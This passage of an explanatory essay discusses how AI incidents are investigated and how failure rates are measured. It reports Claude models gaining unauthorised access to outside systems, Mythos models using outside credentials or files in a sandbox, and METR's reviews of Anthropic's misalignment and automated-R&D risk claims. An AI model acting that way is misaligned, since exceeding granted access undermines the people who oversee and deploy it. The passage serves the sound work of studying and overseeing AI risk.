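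METR wants AI companies to do something similar. According to The Decoder, it has asked them to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. It would prefer independent researchers to carry out these investigations, or at least review them.

A detailed investigation can still blame the wrong thing, since investigators know the outcome and tend to notice whatever seems to lead to it. The impossible tasks in the Hugging Face incident are a plausible cause, but an investigator would also want to know how many agents with impossible tasks simply gave up. AI developers have an advantage over NASA because they can rerun an agent in a sealed environment hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time. They can therefore take a hypothesis from a single event and test it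 by comparing the reruns. This is possible only if the developer keeps the model and lets investigators use it.

### A low failure rate in a less capable model

Even a well-measured low failure rate may not last. After finding four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. Among the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the search flagged for signs of internet access, the rate was one in 2.3 million. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts in which access seemed possible had found three of the incidents, or one in 47,000. In the UK AI Security Institute's test with open internet access, which Anthropic also examined, the rate was about one in five.

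These figures cover different models, tasks and kinds of misbehaviour, so opportunity doesn't explain the whole range. They do show that a rate calculated over all runs can be a very poor guide to what a model does when it has the chance to cause harm.

A model's ability matters as much as its opportunities. For harm that requires skill,

failure rate = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds.

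If a model attempts something seriously harmful in one run in 1,000 and succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it does serious harm in one run in ten million. A more capable successor with the same tendencies might succeed once in ten attempts. It would then do serious harm in one run in 10,000, which is 1,000 times as often.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR made this point in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They assessed the August 2026 report's claim that Anthropic's models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that their developer didn't intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently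 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication or removed passages but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version. An outsider who read only that version would probably have been too reassured.

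A second review suggests that limits on ability may not protect anyone for long. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much greater access to private data and examined the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own case, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

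More capable models sometimes behave better. In Anthropic's weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files far less often than Mythos 5. But nobody can yet predict whether a given behaviour will improve or worsen, and Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. A developer that relies on its model's limited abilities therefore needs new evidence before giving a stronger model the same access.
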